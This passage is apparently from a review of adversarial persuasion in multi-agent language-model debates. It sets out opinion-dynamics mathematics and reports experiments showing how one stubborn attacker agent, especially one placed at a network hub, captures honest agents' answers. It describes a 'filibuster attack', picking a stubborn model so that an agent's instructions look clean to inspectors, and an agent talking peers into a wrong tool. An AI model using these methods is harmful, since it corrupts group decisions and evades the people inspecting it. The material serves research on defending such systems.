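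The evidence for the first cause is good. The second is harder to establish, even though the formula missed the measured values by only 2.5% on average. That average includes errors in both directions, which partly cancel. In the first round, the formula also gives exactly the probability that at least two of three independent answers name the move, which is the calculation Amayuelas and colleagues used for a majority vote. A majority vote would therefore produce the same initial gain without any persuasion. The formula also works only for one option against all the rest. If three options start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, applying the formula to each separately gives probabilities that add up to 0.78 after one round instead of 1.

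A model may also stick to an answer simply because it has already given it. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, the probability that the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice rose from 45.9% when it had seen only the question to 93.0% once the discussion included its own answer. For Inkling, another open model, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that, the probability hardly changed, even when the other member objected. Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer, not to anything in the debate. But the members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, so an observer who judged by tone would have misread how little their positions changed.

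Oh and colleagues' remedy, DReaMAD, has a step for each of the two causes. First, the model restates the game situation and works out a general strategy before choosing a move, which is meant to make the right move more likely from the start. Second, the model writes a different prompt for each agent so that they approach the problem in different ways.

The first step alone raised the share of best moves by 9.5 percentage points over a standard prompting method, averaged over five models and four games. GPT-4o-mini gained 17 points, while the small Qwen3-4B gained nothing. Against GPT-4o, teams using both steps had a win rate 19% higher than teams using ordinary debate. In a separate comparison, different prompts worked better than identical ones, which supports the second step. The method did poorly at Chomp, a game with no known general strategy. It also did not help GPT-4o on everyday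 reasoning questions, where it scored 83.9% and ordinary debate scored 84.3%.

Better play doesn't prove that the entrenchment went away, because the same amplification helps the team when the right move starts above 0.5. All of these agents were also trying to win, and a more varied discussion would not move an agent determined to hold out.

### Thinking before answering

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning, usually called thinking, before they reply. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how thinking affects both the model that is persuading and the model being persuaded. They had seven models, including three whose thinking can be switched on or off, try to persuade one another in pairs. The tests used MMLU questions and 1,000 contested claims. On MMLU, the persuader argued for a fixed wrong option, and the researchers counted only questions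 that the other model had first answered correctly.

Models that thought before answering were harder to mislead. Thinking lowered the rate at which they adopted the wrong option by 3.4 points when the persuader kept its thinking private, and by 10.4 points when the persuader shared it. This firmness was useful because the models had all started with the right answer. The test does not show whether thinking also makes a model more likely to keep a wrong answer.

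On the contested claims, the effect of thinking varied with the persuader. The researchers measured how far a model moved towards the persuader's end of a five-point scale, as a share of the distance it could have moved. When Qwen2.5-7B did the persuading, Hunyuan-7B moved 53% of the way with thinking and 87% without. With three other persuaders, thinking changed the result by 4 percentage points or less.

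Thinking also helped persuaders when they included it in the message, raising their success rate on MMLU by 21 points on average. When they kept it private, success fell by 8.7 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model that thinks about a wrong answer may express doubts about it in its argument.

To find out why visible thinking persuades, they replaced it with other material. Hunyuan-7B did the persuading and Qwen2.5-7B was the target.

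| What the message contained in place of the thinking | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the advantage therefore came from length, and repetition was more persuasive than reasoning. Content also mattered, since adding another model's thinking made the message less persuasive than including no thinking. The result comes from a single pair of small models, and in Hao and colleagues' tests, text without an argument did not make every model more likely to yield. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless warn of a "filibuster attack", in which one agent fills the discussion with long, weak arguments until its conclusion dominates.

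Agents that have been persuaded can go on to persuade others. Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 directly on 10.9% of contested claims. When the message passed through two other agents, each arguing in its own words for the position it had reached, the rate was 31.7%, and with three it was 21.2%. Intermediaries did not raise the rate on factual questions, where it stayed at 8.2% with one or two and fell to 5.7% with three.

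Zhao and colleagues recommend using models that think for agents that make final decisions, such as the one that approves a change to a program. Thinking would also help an attacker, since in their results it makes an agent harder to sway and, if the agent shares its thinking, more persuasive.

### Choosing a stubborn agent instead of instructing one

An attacker who can choose an agent's model, persona or thinking mode may therefore be able to get a stubborn agent without giving it a suspicious instruction. Someone who inspected the agent's instructions and settings would find nothing unusual. This is an inference, because none of the four experiments let an attacker make such a choice and then measured the damage to a group.

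If the inference is right, the choice of model probably matters most. On Li and colleagues' science questions, agents without a persona resisted their partner's answer in 17.3% of cases on GPT-4o, 42.8% on DeepSeek-V3 and 59.2% on Gemini-1.5-Pro. The models therefore differed by up to 42 points, while the personas differed in insistence by less than 5 on average. Gemini was also the firmest when it was wrong, resisting the correct answer in 46.4% of cases compared with 11.0% for GPT-4o. A demographic persona would do more to make an agent persuasive than to make it firm. An explicitly stubborn personality is easier to spot, but even that may not look hostile, since Ju and colleagues class one as benign in their number-agreement games.

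Agents may also drift from their personas over time. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that they matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. Resistance to influence seems to last longer. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that agents on the same network showed strong inertia and adapted very little to the agents they interacted with. This is the closest thing to unprompted stubbornness outside the laboratory, but its cause is uncertain. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that Moltbook's public records do not show how far the agents act on their own and how far their users steer them.

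## The mathematics of how one unyielding agent takes over a network

In the experiments so far, a stubborn agent sometimes won over most of its group and sometimes had almost no effect. In a paper at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, Abedini and colleagues use a model from sociology to explain the difference. If honest agents let go of their starting beliefs entirely, one attacker that never changes its opinion will eventually bring all of them to that opinion. If they keep some attachment to their starting beliefs, the attacker's opinion accounts for only part of their final opinions. The size of that part depends on where the attacker sits in the network, how easily the honest agents yield, and how much attention they pay to the attacker.

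### From averaging to the Friedkin-Johnsen model

The American statistician Morris DeGroot published the basic model of such a discussion in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number. Here it can stand for the probability that the agent gives to the attacker's wrong answer, so 0 means complete rejection and 1 complete acceptance. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears:

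b_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

Here b_i(t) is agent i's opinion after round t, and the influence weight w_ij is the share of its attention that agent i gives to agent j. Σ_j means adding up over all the agents j that agent i hears, which may include itself. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

A DeGroot group always reaches agreement if every agent can influence every other, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. They agree on a weighted average of their starting opinions. An agent's starting opinion gets more weight if others listen to that agent, and more still if those others are influential.

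The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a pull towards the starting belief. Abedini and colleagues use this version:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)[α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

The first term is the agent's belief before the discussion, s_i, multiplied by the agent's stubbornness, γ_i. The square bracket has the remaining weight, 1 − γ_i. Inside it, the agent's current opinion is weighted by the peer resistance, α_i, and what the agent hears from its neighbours is weighted by 1 − α_i.

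For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3 started with an opinion of 0 and now has an opinion of 0.3. If its neighbours' opinions average 0.5, its next opinion is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.35.

Stubbornness and peer resistance both slow changes in an agent's opinion. Peer resistance ties the agent to its latest opinion, even if that opinion has already drifted from where it began, while stubbornness pulls the agent back toward its starting belief in every round.

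The agents exchange ordinary text and never calculate any of this. The researchers fit the formula to the resulting opinions afterwards, and it matched closely for most of the models they tried.

### One agent that never moves

Suppose every honest agent has γ = 0 and α below 1, and the attacker has α = 1, so its opinion stays at 1. In a fully connected network, let all honest agents start at 0 and give the attacker weight w. Let D be their distance from the attacker's opinion.

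In the next round, an honest agent puts weight α on its own opinion, which is D away from the attacker's. It puts (1 − α)(1 − w) on the other honest agents, who are also D away, and (1 − α)w on the attacker, whose distance is zero. The new distance is therefore

D(t+1) = [1 − (1 − α)w] × D(t)

The bracket is below 1 whenever α is below 1 and w is above 0. The distance shrinks by the same proportion each round and approaches zero, because no term in the formula pulls the honest agents back.

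The argument also works if the honest agents start with different opinions and some never hear the attacker directly, as long as a chain of messages leads from the attacker to each of them. Let D now be the largest distance between an honest agent's opinion and the attacker's. Every new opinion is an average of opinions that are at most D away, so D can't grow. After one round, the agents that hear the attacker have given its opinion some weight. After two rounds, so have the agents that hear those agents, and so on. Once the attacker's opinion has reached every honest agent, each has given it at least some small weight c and is at most (1 − c)D away. Each repetition of this process shrinks the distance by at least the same factor, so D shrinks toward zero.

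An agent with very little weight can win completely. Abedini and colleagues' result for fully connected groups without a perfectly stubborn member helps to explain why. Each agent's share of the final agreement in such a group is proportional to w/(1 − α). Six agents with equal weights and α = 0.3 each have a one-sixth share. If one of them raises its α to 0.93, its 1 − α falls from 0.7 to 0.07, and its share grows to two thirds. As α approaches 1, the share approaches 100%, whatever the agent's weight.

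A small weight makes the takeover slow. With α = 0.9 and w = 0.01, the bracket is 0.999, and the honest agents need 693 rounds to get halfway to the attacker's opinion. In a ten-round debate they would move 1% of the way there. The attacker's position in the network also affects the speed. The next table gives the honest agents' opinion in a group of six, with α = 0.3. Each agent divides its attention equally among its neighbours, so w is 0.2 in the fully connected network and for the hub of a star, while a leaf gives all its attention to the hub.

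| Round | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf (the other leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

All three columns end at 1 if the discussion goes on long enough. But an attacker at the hub brings the leaves close to 1 in two rounds, while an attacker at a leaf needs about ten rounds to bring the other leaves halfway there.

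### When honest agents keep their starting beliefs

The attacker takes over completely only if γ, the honest agents' stubbornness, is exactly zero. If they are even slightly stubborn, their opinions settle somewhere between their starting beliefs and the attacker's opinion.

To find out where, look for the point at which another round changes nothing. Write b for an honest agent's final opinion, s for its starting belief and P for the weighted average of what it hears. Then

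b = γs + (1 − γ)αb + (1 − γ)(1 − α)P

Moving the terms with b to one side and dividing gives

b = (1 − ψ)s + ψP, where ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − α + γα)

The number ψ is the agent's susceptibility, the share of its final opinion that comes from others. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, ψ is 0.56/0.76, or about 0.74.

If the attacker's opinion is 1 and all the honest agents start at 0, the average of all final opinions equals the attacker's share, because the honest starting beliefs add nothing to it. We can calculate this average for each of the three network positions.

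If the attacker is the hub, each leaf hears nothing else. P is 1, and every leaf ends at ψ.

In a fully connected network, each honest agent gives weight w to the attacker and 1 − w to the other honest agents. All honest agents end at the same opinion x, so x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], which gives x = ψw/[1 − ψ(1 − w)].

If the attacker is a leaf, it reaches the other leaves only through the honest hub. The hub ends at h = ψ[w + (1 − w)l], where l is the opinion of the honest leaves, and they end at l = ψh. Together these give h = ψw/[1 − ψ²(1 − w)]. ψ is squared because influence from one honest leaf to another passes through two agents that each absorb only part of it.

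Each share is the sum of the final opinions divided by N, the number of agents including the attacker. The last column gives the condition for the share to exceed one half, which Abedini and colleagues count as a hijacked consensus.

| Attacker's position | Attacker's share of the final average | Above one half if |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N | ψ > (N − 2)/[2(N − 1)] |
| Fully connected | 1/N + (N − 1)wψ/(N[1 − ψ(1 − w)]) | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ)/(Nψ) |
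| Leaf | 1/N + wψ[1 + (N − 2)ψ]/(N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)]) | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²)/[2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²] |

The hub's share doesn't depend on w, because a leaf has no neighbor other than the hub. For any ψ and w between 0 and 1, the hub is the strongest position and a leaf is the weakest.

Here are the results for six agents with α = 0.3 and w = 0.2, at two levels of stubbornness.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' final opinions, γ = 0.2 | Attacker's share, γ = 0.2 | Honest agents' final opinions, γ = 0.5 | Attacker's share, γ = 0.5 |
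|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Fully connected | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Leaf | hub 0.26, leaves 0.19 | 0.34 | hub 0.10, leaves 0.04 | 0.21 |

With γ = 0.2, the attacker at the hub needs ψ to exceed only 0.4 and is far past that threshold. In the fully connected network, the attacker dominates once w passes about 0.24, a little more than the equal weight of 0.2. An attacker at a leaf would need half of the hub's attention. With γ = 0.5, susceptibility falls to 0.41. The attacker in the fully connected network would then need 95% of everyone's attention, and an attacker at a leaf could not dominate even with all of the hub's attention.

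An attacker can hold more than half of the group's average opinion without persuading any honest agent to favour its answer, because the average includes the attacker's own opinion. With γ = 0.5, an attacker at the hub has 51% of the average, but each leaf gives its answer only a 41% chance. If there are two possible answers, the group still votes five to one for the right one. The honest agents in the example lean towards the attacker's answer only under stricter conditions. When the attacker is the hub, ψ must exceed 1/2. In a fully connected network, w must exceed (1 − ψ)/ψ, which is 0.36 when γ = 0.2. For the leaves to follow another leaf, w must exceed (1 − ψ²)/ψ², which is 0.84 for the same γ. These conditions are the same for a group of any size. They are also the limits that Abedini and colleagues' thresholds approach in very large groups, where the attacker's own opinion hardly affects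 the average.

### Reducing the attacker's share

The shares depend only on N, ψ and w, so a designer can change the shares by adding honest agents, making them less susceptible, or reducing the attention they give to the attacker.

Adding honest agents works well in a fully connected network if the agents spread their attention equally, because each new agent then reduces the attacker's share of that attention. In the table, γ is fixed at 0.2 and α at 0.3.

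| Agents in total | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 21 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

An attacker at the hub loses almost no influence as honest leaves are added. A new leaf hears only the hub, so it ends at ψ like the others, and the existing leaves can't hear the newcomer except through the attacker. As the group grows, the attacker's share falls towards ψ but never below it. If ψ is above one half, no number of honest leaves can bring the share below one half. Connecting the leaves to one another would help more than adding more leaves. In the six-agent example, linking every agent to every other cuts the share from 0.78 to 0.47.

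Growing the network also helps less if the attacker keeps the other agents' attention. If it is so insistent that every honest agent keeps giving it 20% of their attention, however many others are talking, its share in the fully connected network falls from 0.47 to 0.36 and no further.

The second lever is susceptibility. Abedini and colleagues suggest raising γ by giving an agent strict instructions or tying it to a verified database, and raising α by telling the agent to examine peers' claims before accepting them. Raising γ does not have the same effect as raising α, as the values of ψ show.

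| Stubbornness | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

If γ is zero, peer resistance only delays the takeover, which matters in a short discussion but not in a long one. An agent that examines every argument carefully but gives its first judgement no lasting weight is therefore still exposed. If the agent has some stubbornness (γ > 0), peer resistance considerably strengthens its protection. A hub attacker can't win over the leaves if ψ is below one half, which requires γ to be above (1 − α)/(2 − α), or 0.41 when α = 0.3.

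Reducing w is the most selective of the three because it leaves the honest agents as open to one another as before. In the fully connected example, cutting the attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers its share to 0.27, the same effect as raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5. It is hard to know whose weight to cut, and one solution is to base each agent's weight on its past accuracy. Even that can't help a leaf whose only neighbour is the attacker at the hub. The leaf's weights must add up to 1, so it can discount the attacker only by giving more weight to itself, which means raising γ or α.

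### The cost of firm honest agents

Stubbornness makes an honest agent resist all influence, including from honest peers who are right. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* that agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen model usually don't reach a consensus if they keep some weight on their starting beliefs. In a fully connected group where everyone weighs the same average, two agents with equal γ and α keep a fraction 1 − ψ of their original disagreement. In the example, 26% remains with γ = 0.2 and 59% with γ = 0.5, so the group deadlocks if its decisions must be unanimous.

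Firmness also preserves honest mistakes. In a group of six honest agents with equal weights, five start at 0 and one wrongly starts at 1. With γ = 0.2, the mistaken agent ends at 0.39 and leans towards the right answer, but with γ = 0.5 it ends at 0.66 and is still wrong.

If only some of the agents are firm, they gain influence over the rest. In this group, each agent's share of the final average is proportional to its 1 − ψ. Six equally firm agents have about 17% each. If the mistaken agent has γ = 0.5 and the other five have 0.2, its share rises to 31%. The formula doesn't account for correctness, so a firm agent gains the same influence whether it is right or wrong. Abedini and colleagues warn that less competent honest agents could skew a group's decision in this way. Making all the honest agents firmer restores equal shares, but it also preserves more of their disagreement.

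An agent doesn't have to hold out forever to benefit. In *Intransigence or compromise*, Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) study a series of discussions, each starting from the opinions the last one produced. After each discussion the agents vote, and the result is the median opinion. If the result is too far from an agent's own view, that agent becomes fully stubborn in the next discussion. Otherwise it is willing to compromise. The work concerns negotiation in general, and researchers have applied the same kind of model to the United Nations climate talks that led to the Paris Agreement.

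In their example, one of five agents starts at 1 and the others at 0. An agent that is willing to compromise has a stubbornness of 0.1. If all five compromise throughout, they agree on 1/5, the plain average. Under the voting rule, the lone agent sees that the median is 0 and refuses to move. The first discussion brings the other four to about 0.64. That is close enough for the lone agent to start compromising, and the group agrees on 5/7, or about 0.71, so refusing to move in one discussion more than triples the lone agent's influence.

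In the same model, firmness can lead to deadlock. Wang and colleagues prove that the group will agree if each agent accepts results that differ from its own opinion by up to half the initial range of opinions, and that no smaller tolerance guarantees agreement. For example, if half the agents start at 0 and half at 1, the median is 0.5. If every agent finds that too far from its own opinion, they all become fully stubborn and their opinions never change.

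The protection that γ gives against an attacker also weakens over a series of discussions if the system stores each conclusion and starts the next discussion from it. The calculation for six agents assumed that the honest ones always return to their original beliefs. Here, γ instead pulls them back towards an opinion that the attacker has already shifted. With γ = 0.2 in the fully connected example, the honest agents' opinion is 0.36 after the first discussion, 0.59 after the second and 0.74 after the third. Over enough discussions, they again converge to the attacker's opinion.

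### Where language models depart from the formula

The takeover argument depends on agents averaging the opinions they hear. Several experiments suggest that language models only partly do this, because they also drift towards opinions of their own.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, with no attacker among them, discussed subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The DeGroot model predicted the speed of agreement well. The time disagreement took to halve closely followed the value calculated from the network's weights, and better-connected groups agreed faster. But the model predicted what the groups would agree on no better than guessing, with 32% of its forecasts of the final opinions (for, neutral or against) correct. Groups that started strongly in favour of Bitcoin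 could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to become more favourable to it.

Probine and colleagues added a term for such a tendency to the formula, a constant pull towards an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. In networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents, this reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

The extra pull changes the takeover result. Mathematically, it works like stubbornness, except that it draws the agent to the model's usual opinion instead of the agent's own starting belief. If the usual opinion is correct, the pull prevents the attacker from winning completely, even when the honest agents have γ = 0. If the model already leans towards the attacker's answer, the pull helps the attacker. A common misconception should therefore be easier for an attacker to spread than an arbitrary error, although neither of these two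 studies tested this.

Models differ in how much they need the extra term. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave groups of three agents a list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Some groups became more confident in the correct disease than any member had been at the start. Averaging can't produce that, even with a pull towards the starting beliefs, because an average never lies outside the range of its inputs. Their model therefore gives each agent a hidden "anchor", an internal belief that they estimated from the course of the discussion.

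They then tried to predict how opinions would change from round to round in discussions they had left out of the calculation. This is a stricter test than predicting the opinions themselves, which often change little between rounds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the model with anchors explained 44% of the variation in these changes, while the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models explained only about 5%. For gpt-oss-20b, the anchors made predictions much worse, and the two older models did better, at 12% to 13%. For Qwen3-32B, all three models explained about a tenth. These figures are rough because they come from only ten medical cases, with three runs of each.

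The strongest evidence against a simple takeover comes from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026). Dhayalkar told eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, what a peer believed about a claim and measured how their own belief changed. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new beliefs lay outside the range between the model's old belief and the peer's. When those two beliefs differed clearly, the model moved away from the peer's belief in 5% to 24% of cases. Averaging the two beliefs with positive weights cannot produce such a move.

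Dhayalkar then used the measured reactions to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Permanently committing up to 10% of the agents to the belief that a claim was true moved the population's average belief by at most 0.15. Simple averaging predicts a much larger shift. If agents went halfway towards each opinion they heard and a tenth of those opinions came from committed agents, a population starting at 0.5 would reach about 0.85. However, the committed agents often prevented agreement. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% among simulated Qwen2.5-3B agents and from 100% to zero among Llama-3.1-8B agents.

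The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. This doesn't refute the result about hubs, because the large simulations used random networks and never tested a star with a committed agent at its centre. The agents also reacted only to the level of belief stated in a short message, whereas the attacker in Abedini and colleagues' experiments argues its case and answers objections.

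## Testing the mathematics on six language models

The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts that an attacker does the most damage at the centre of a star-shaped network and the least at its edge, and that making honest agents firmer or adding more of them limits the damage. Abedini and colleagues tested this on groups of language models in what CISPA lists as an ICML workshop paper. As predicted, the centre was by far the strongest position for an attacker. These defences worked unevenly, and other studies suggest that the formula is better at reproducing the opinions agents report than at explaining why those opinions change.

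### How the experiment worked

The six models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b, and three other open models: Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. The groups discussed 200 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Half came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with plausible wrong options, and half from ToolBench, where the task is to choose the right software tool for a request. The agents saw the tools' names but not their full descriptions.

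Each group had four, six or eight agents, including one attacker. The attacker received a randomly chosen wrong answer, presented it as its own opinion and rebutted anyone who disagreed. All agents first answered the question alone and then discussed it for ten rounds.

In every round, each agent wrote its reasons, its chosen answer and a probability for each of the five options. It might give 0.7 to option A and divide the remaining 0.3 among the other four. These probabilities are the opinions in the formula, and those from the round before the discussion are the starting beliefs.

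One ToolBench discussion among six Gemini agents shows how an attack can spread. The task was to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account, and all five honest agents first chose the correct tool, SMS_v2. The attacker, at a leaf, argued that this obvious name was a trap and the real tool was petFood. The hub switched to petFood in the next round, the other four honest agents switched one round later, and the group stayed unanimous to the end. Full tool descriptions would have let the honest agents check the attacker's claim.

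### How closely the formula fits

After each discussion, the researchers searched for the values of γ, α and the influence weights that brought the formula's predicted opinions closest to the reported ones. In a harder test, they chose the values from rounds 0–7 only and used the formula to predict rounds 8–10.

R² measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average. The table gives R² for CommonsenseQA before the slash and for ToolBench after it.

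| Model | Fit to all rounds | Prediction of rounds 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 / 0.982 | 0.966 / 0.962 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 / 0.978 | 0.965 / 0.968 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 / 0.976 | 0.945 / 0.945 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.956 / 0.947 | 0.927 / 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 / 0.944 | 0.857 / 0.899 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.853 / 0.851 | 0.772 / 0.766 |

Over all rounds, the formula's typical error was about 0.05 for Gemini and 0.14 for Ministral, on a scale from 0 to 1.

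These scores are less impressive than they look, because opinions often barely change between rounds. Suppose an agent gives one option a probability of 0.80 and the other four 0.05 each, then in the next round gives the first 0.84 and the others 0.04 each. A forecast of no change has an R² of 0.996 on the five probabilities, but an R² of 0 on the five changes. Abedini and colleagues note that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so rounds 8–10 often contain little change to predict. A fair test would compare the formula with a forecast that opinions stay where they were in round 7.

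Pokharel and Dantu did measure how well the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained changes in opinion during their discussions of medical diagnoses. Its average R² was only 0.30 to 0.37, depending on the language model, even on the discussions used to fit it. The tasks and models differ from those in the CISPA experiment, but the gap suggests that a high score on opinions is weak evidence that a formula explains how they change.

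The honest agents' instructions may also have improved the fit. Abedini and colleagues controlled how readily an agent yielded, in part by telling it how far to shift its belief. Highly agreeable agents were told to shift by 70–80% when a peer gave reasons, and moderately agreeable ones by 30–40% when a peer exposed a real flaw. An agent that follows such an instruction moves a fixed share of the way towards its peers, much as it would under the formula.

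A later CISPA study, *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers instead gave agents a role, a style of speaking, an area of expertise or no extra instruction. The formula's average squared error was about 0.002, as small as for the best-fitting models in the first experiment. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent.

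### How much the attacker's position matters

The attack success rate in this experiment is the number of times an honest agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one under attack, divided by the number of honest agents times the number of questions. With five honest agents and 80 questions, for example, 132 switches out of a possible 400 give a rate of 0.33. Any wrong final answer counts, even if it isn't the attacker's. To exclude questions that a group would have got wrong anyway, the researchers used only those that every honest agent answered correctly in the last round when no attacker was present.

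The table gives the rates for groups of six, averaged over both sets of questions and four combinations of instructions to the honest agents.

| Model | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
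| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

An attacker at the hub turned just over three of the five honest agents on average. Without an attacker, the average rate was 0.04.

The experiment strongly supports the prediction about the hub. The attacker did better at the hub than in a fully connected network in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, question set and instructions. The rest of the predicted ranking is less certain, because attackers in fully connected networks did better than attackers at a leaf in 37 combinations, and the other 11 were ties or small reversals.

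Gemini and Ministral account for much of the average switching rate in fully connected networks. Their agents switched about two thirds of the time, while the rates for the other four models were between 0.09 and 0.24. GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b agents were fairly safe when they could hear several honest peers, but lost most of their right answers when they could hear only the attacker. Gemini agents hardly ever lost a right answer without an attacker (0.02), so general unreliability does not explain their weakness.

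The rate counts individual agents, so it does not show how often the group's majority was wrong. The detailed results all come from tests with the same stubborn and highly persuasive attacker, so they confirm the effect of position but cannot separate the effect of stubbornness from that of persuasiveness.

### Firmer and more persuasive honest agents

Half of these tests used highly agreeable honest agents, which the researchers had told to change their beliefs at least 80% of the time. The average rates therefore partly reflect that instruction, and splitting the results by instruction shows its effect.

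| Instructions to the honest agents | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly agreeable, not persuasive | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Highly agreeable, moderately persuasive | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Moderately agreeable, not persuasive | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Moderately agreeable, moderately persuasive | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Being less agreeable and more persuasive roughly halved the attacker's success in every position. Without Ministral, the rates in the last row would be 0.36, 0.12 and 0.08.

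The instructions did little to protect Ministral, the smallest model. An attacker at the hub turned Ministral agents at a rate of 0.73 to 0.91 whatever their instructions, and the rate for an attacker at a leaf never fell below 0.47. Abedini and colleagues suggest that such a small model struggles to maintain the traits it is given. A defence that relies on instructions alone therefore needs a model that can follow them.

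Abedini and colleagues found that making honest agents more persuasive gave the most consistent improvement. In the formula, this should help by drawing attention away from the attacker. That can't explain the improvement when the attacker is at the hub, because the honest agents at the leaves hear only the attacker. Even in that arrangement, moderately agreeable agents switched less often when they were more persuasive, at a rate of 0.43 instead of 0.58. An agent told to argue for its answer is probably also less likely to change it.

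The formula also predicts that more agreeable agents are always easier to capture, but in fully connected networks, two models were harder to capture when highly agreeable than when moderately agreeable. The attacker's success rate was 0.03 rather than 0.16 for GPT-5 mini, and 0.05 rather than 0.14 for gpt-oss-120b. With the attacker at the hub, high agreeableness had the predicted effect, raising the rate from 0.47 to 0.83 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.21 to 0.95 for gpt-oss-120b.

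A plausible explanation is that agreeable agents follow the majority. In a fully connected group of six, each honest agent hears from four honest peers and one attacker, and highly agreeable agents had instructions to shift even further when several peers agreed. The formula doesn't capture this because it gives the attacker a fixed share of attention however many peers contradict it. Following the majority protects a group only while most members are right, and it can't help a leaf agent that hears only from the hub.

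### Larger groups

Abedini and colleagues tested the effect of group size by comparing groups of four to eight agents, in which the honest agents were moderately agreeable and moderately persuasive. The attacker's success rate generally fell as the groups grew. It fell most in fully connected networks and when the attacker was at a leaf, while an attacker at the hub kept much of its advantage.

The formula predicts the same contrast. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.3, going from four agents to eight cuts the attacker's share of the average opinion from 0.61 to 0.38 in a fully connected network, but only from 0.80 to 0.77 when the attacker is at the hub. Each extra agent also takes computing time.

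### Opinions that leave the starting range

In Pokharel and Dantu's discussions, agents' opinions moved outside the range of their starting opinions, which the formula does not allow. In one group, three Llama agents first gave the correct diagnosis, COVID, a probability of about 0.60, and the probability later reached 0.93.

How often this happens depends on the threshold used. At least one agent's confidence in the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above every starting value in 77% of Llama-3.1-70B's discussions, 27% of gpt-oss-20b's and 23% of Qwen3-32B's. With a threshold of 0.02, the figure was about 75% for all three models.

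An attack makes the rule less restrictive. If the attacker gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the honest agents start near 0, almost any later belief in that answer falls within the permitted range. The rule matters more for the right answer. Honest agents that can become more confident through discussion than any of them was at first may be safer than the formula predicts, but they may also reinforce a shared mistake. The Llama groups, whose opinions moved most, favoured the correct diagnosis in 43% of their final rounds, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

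Pokharel and Dantu attribute the extra movement to the agents' hidden anchors, which they inferred from the opinions without looking inside the models. Their study weakens the case for the formula as an account of how opinions move. It gives no evidence about whether a hub is more dangerous than a leaf, because the groups had no attacker and each agent heard just one neighbour.

### Built-in opinions instead of starting beliefs

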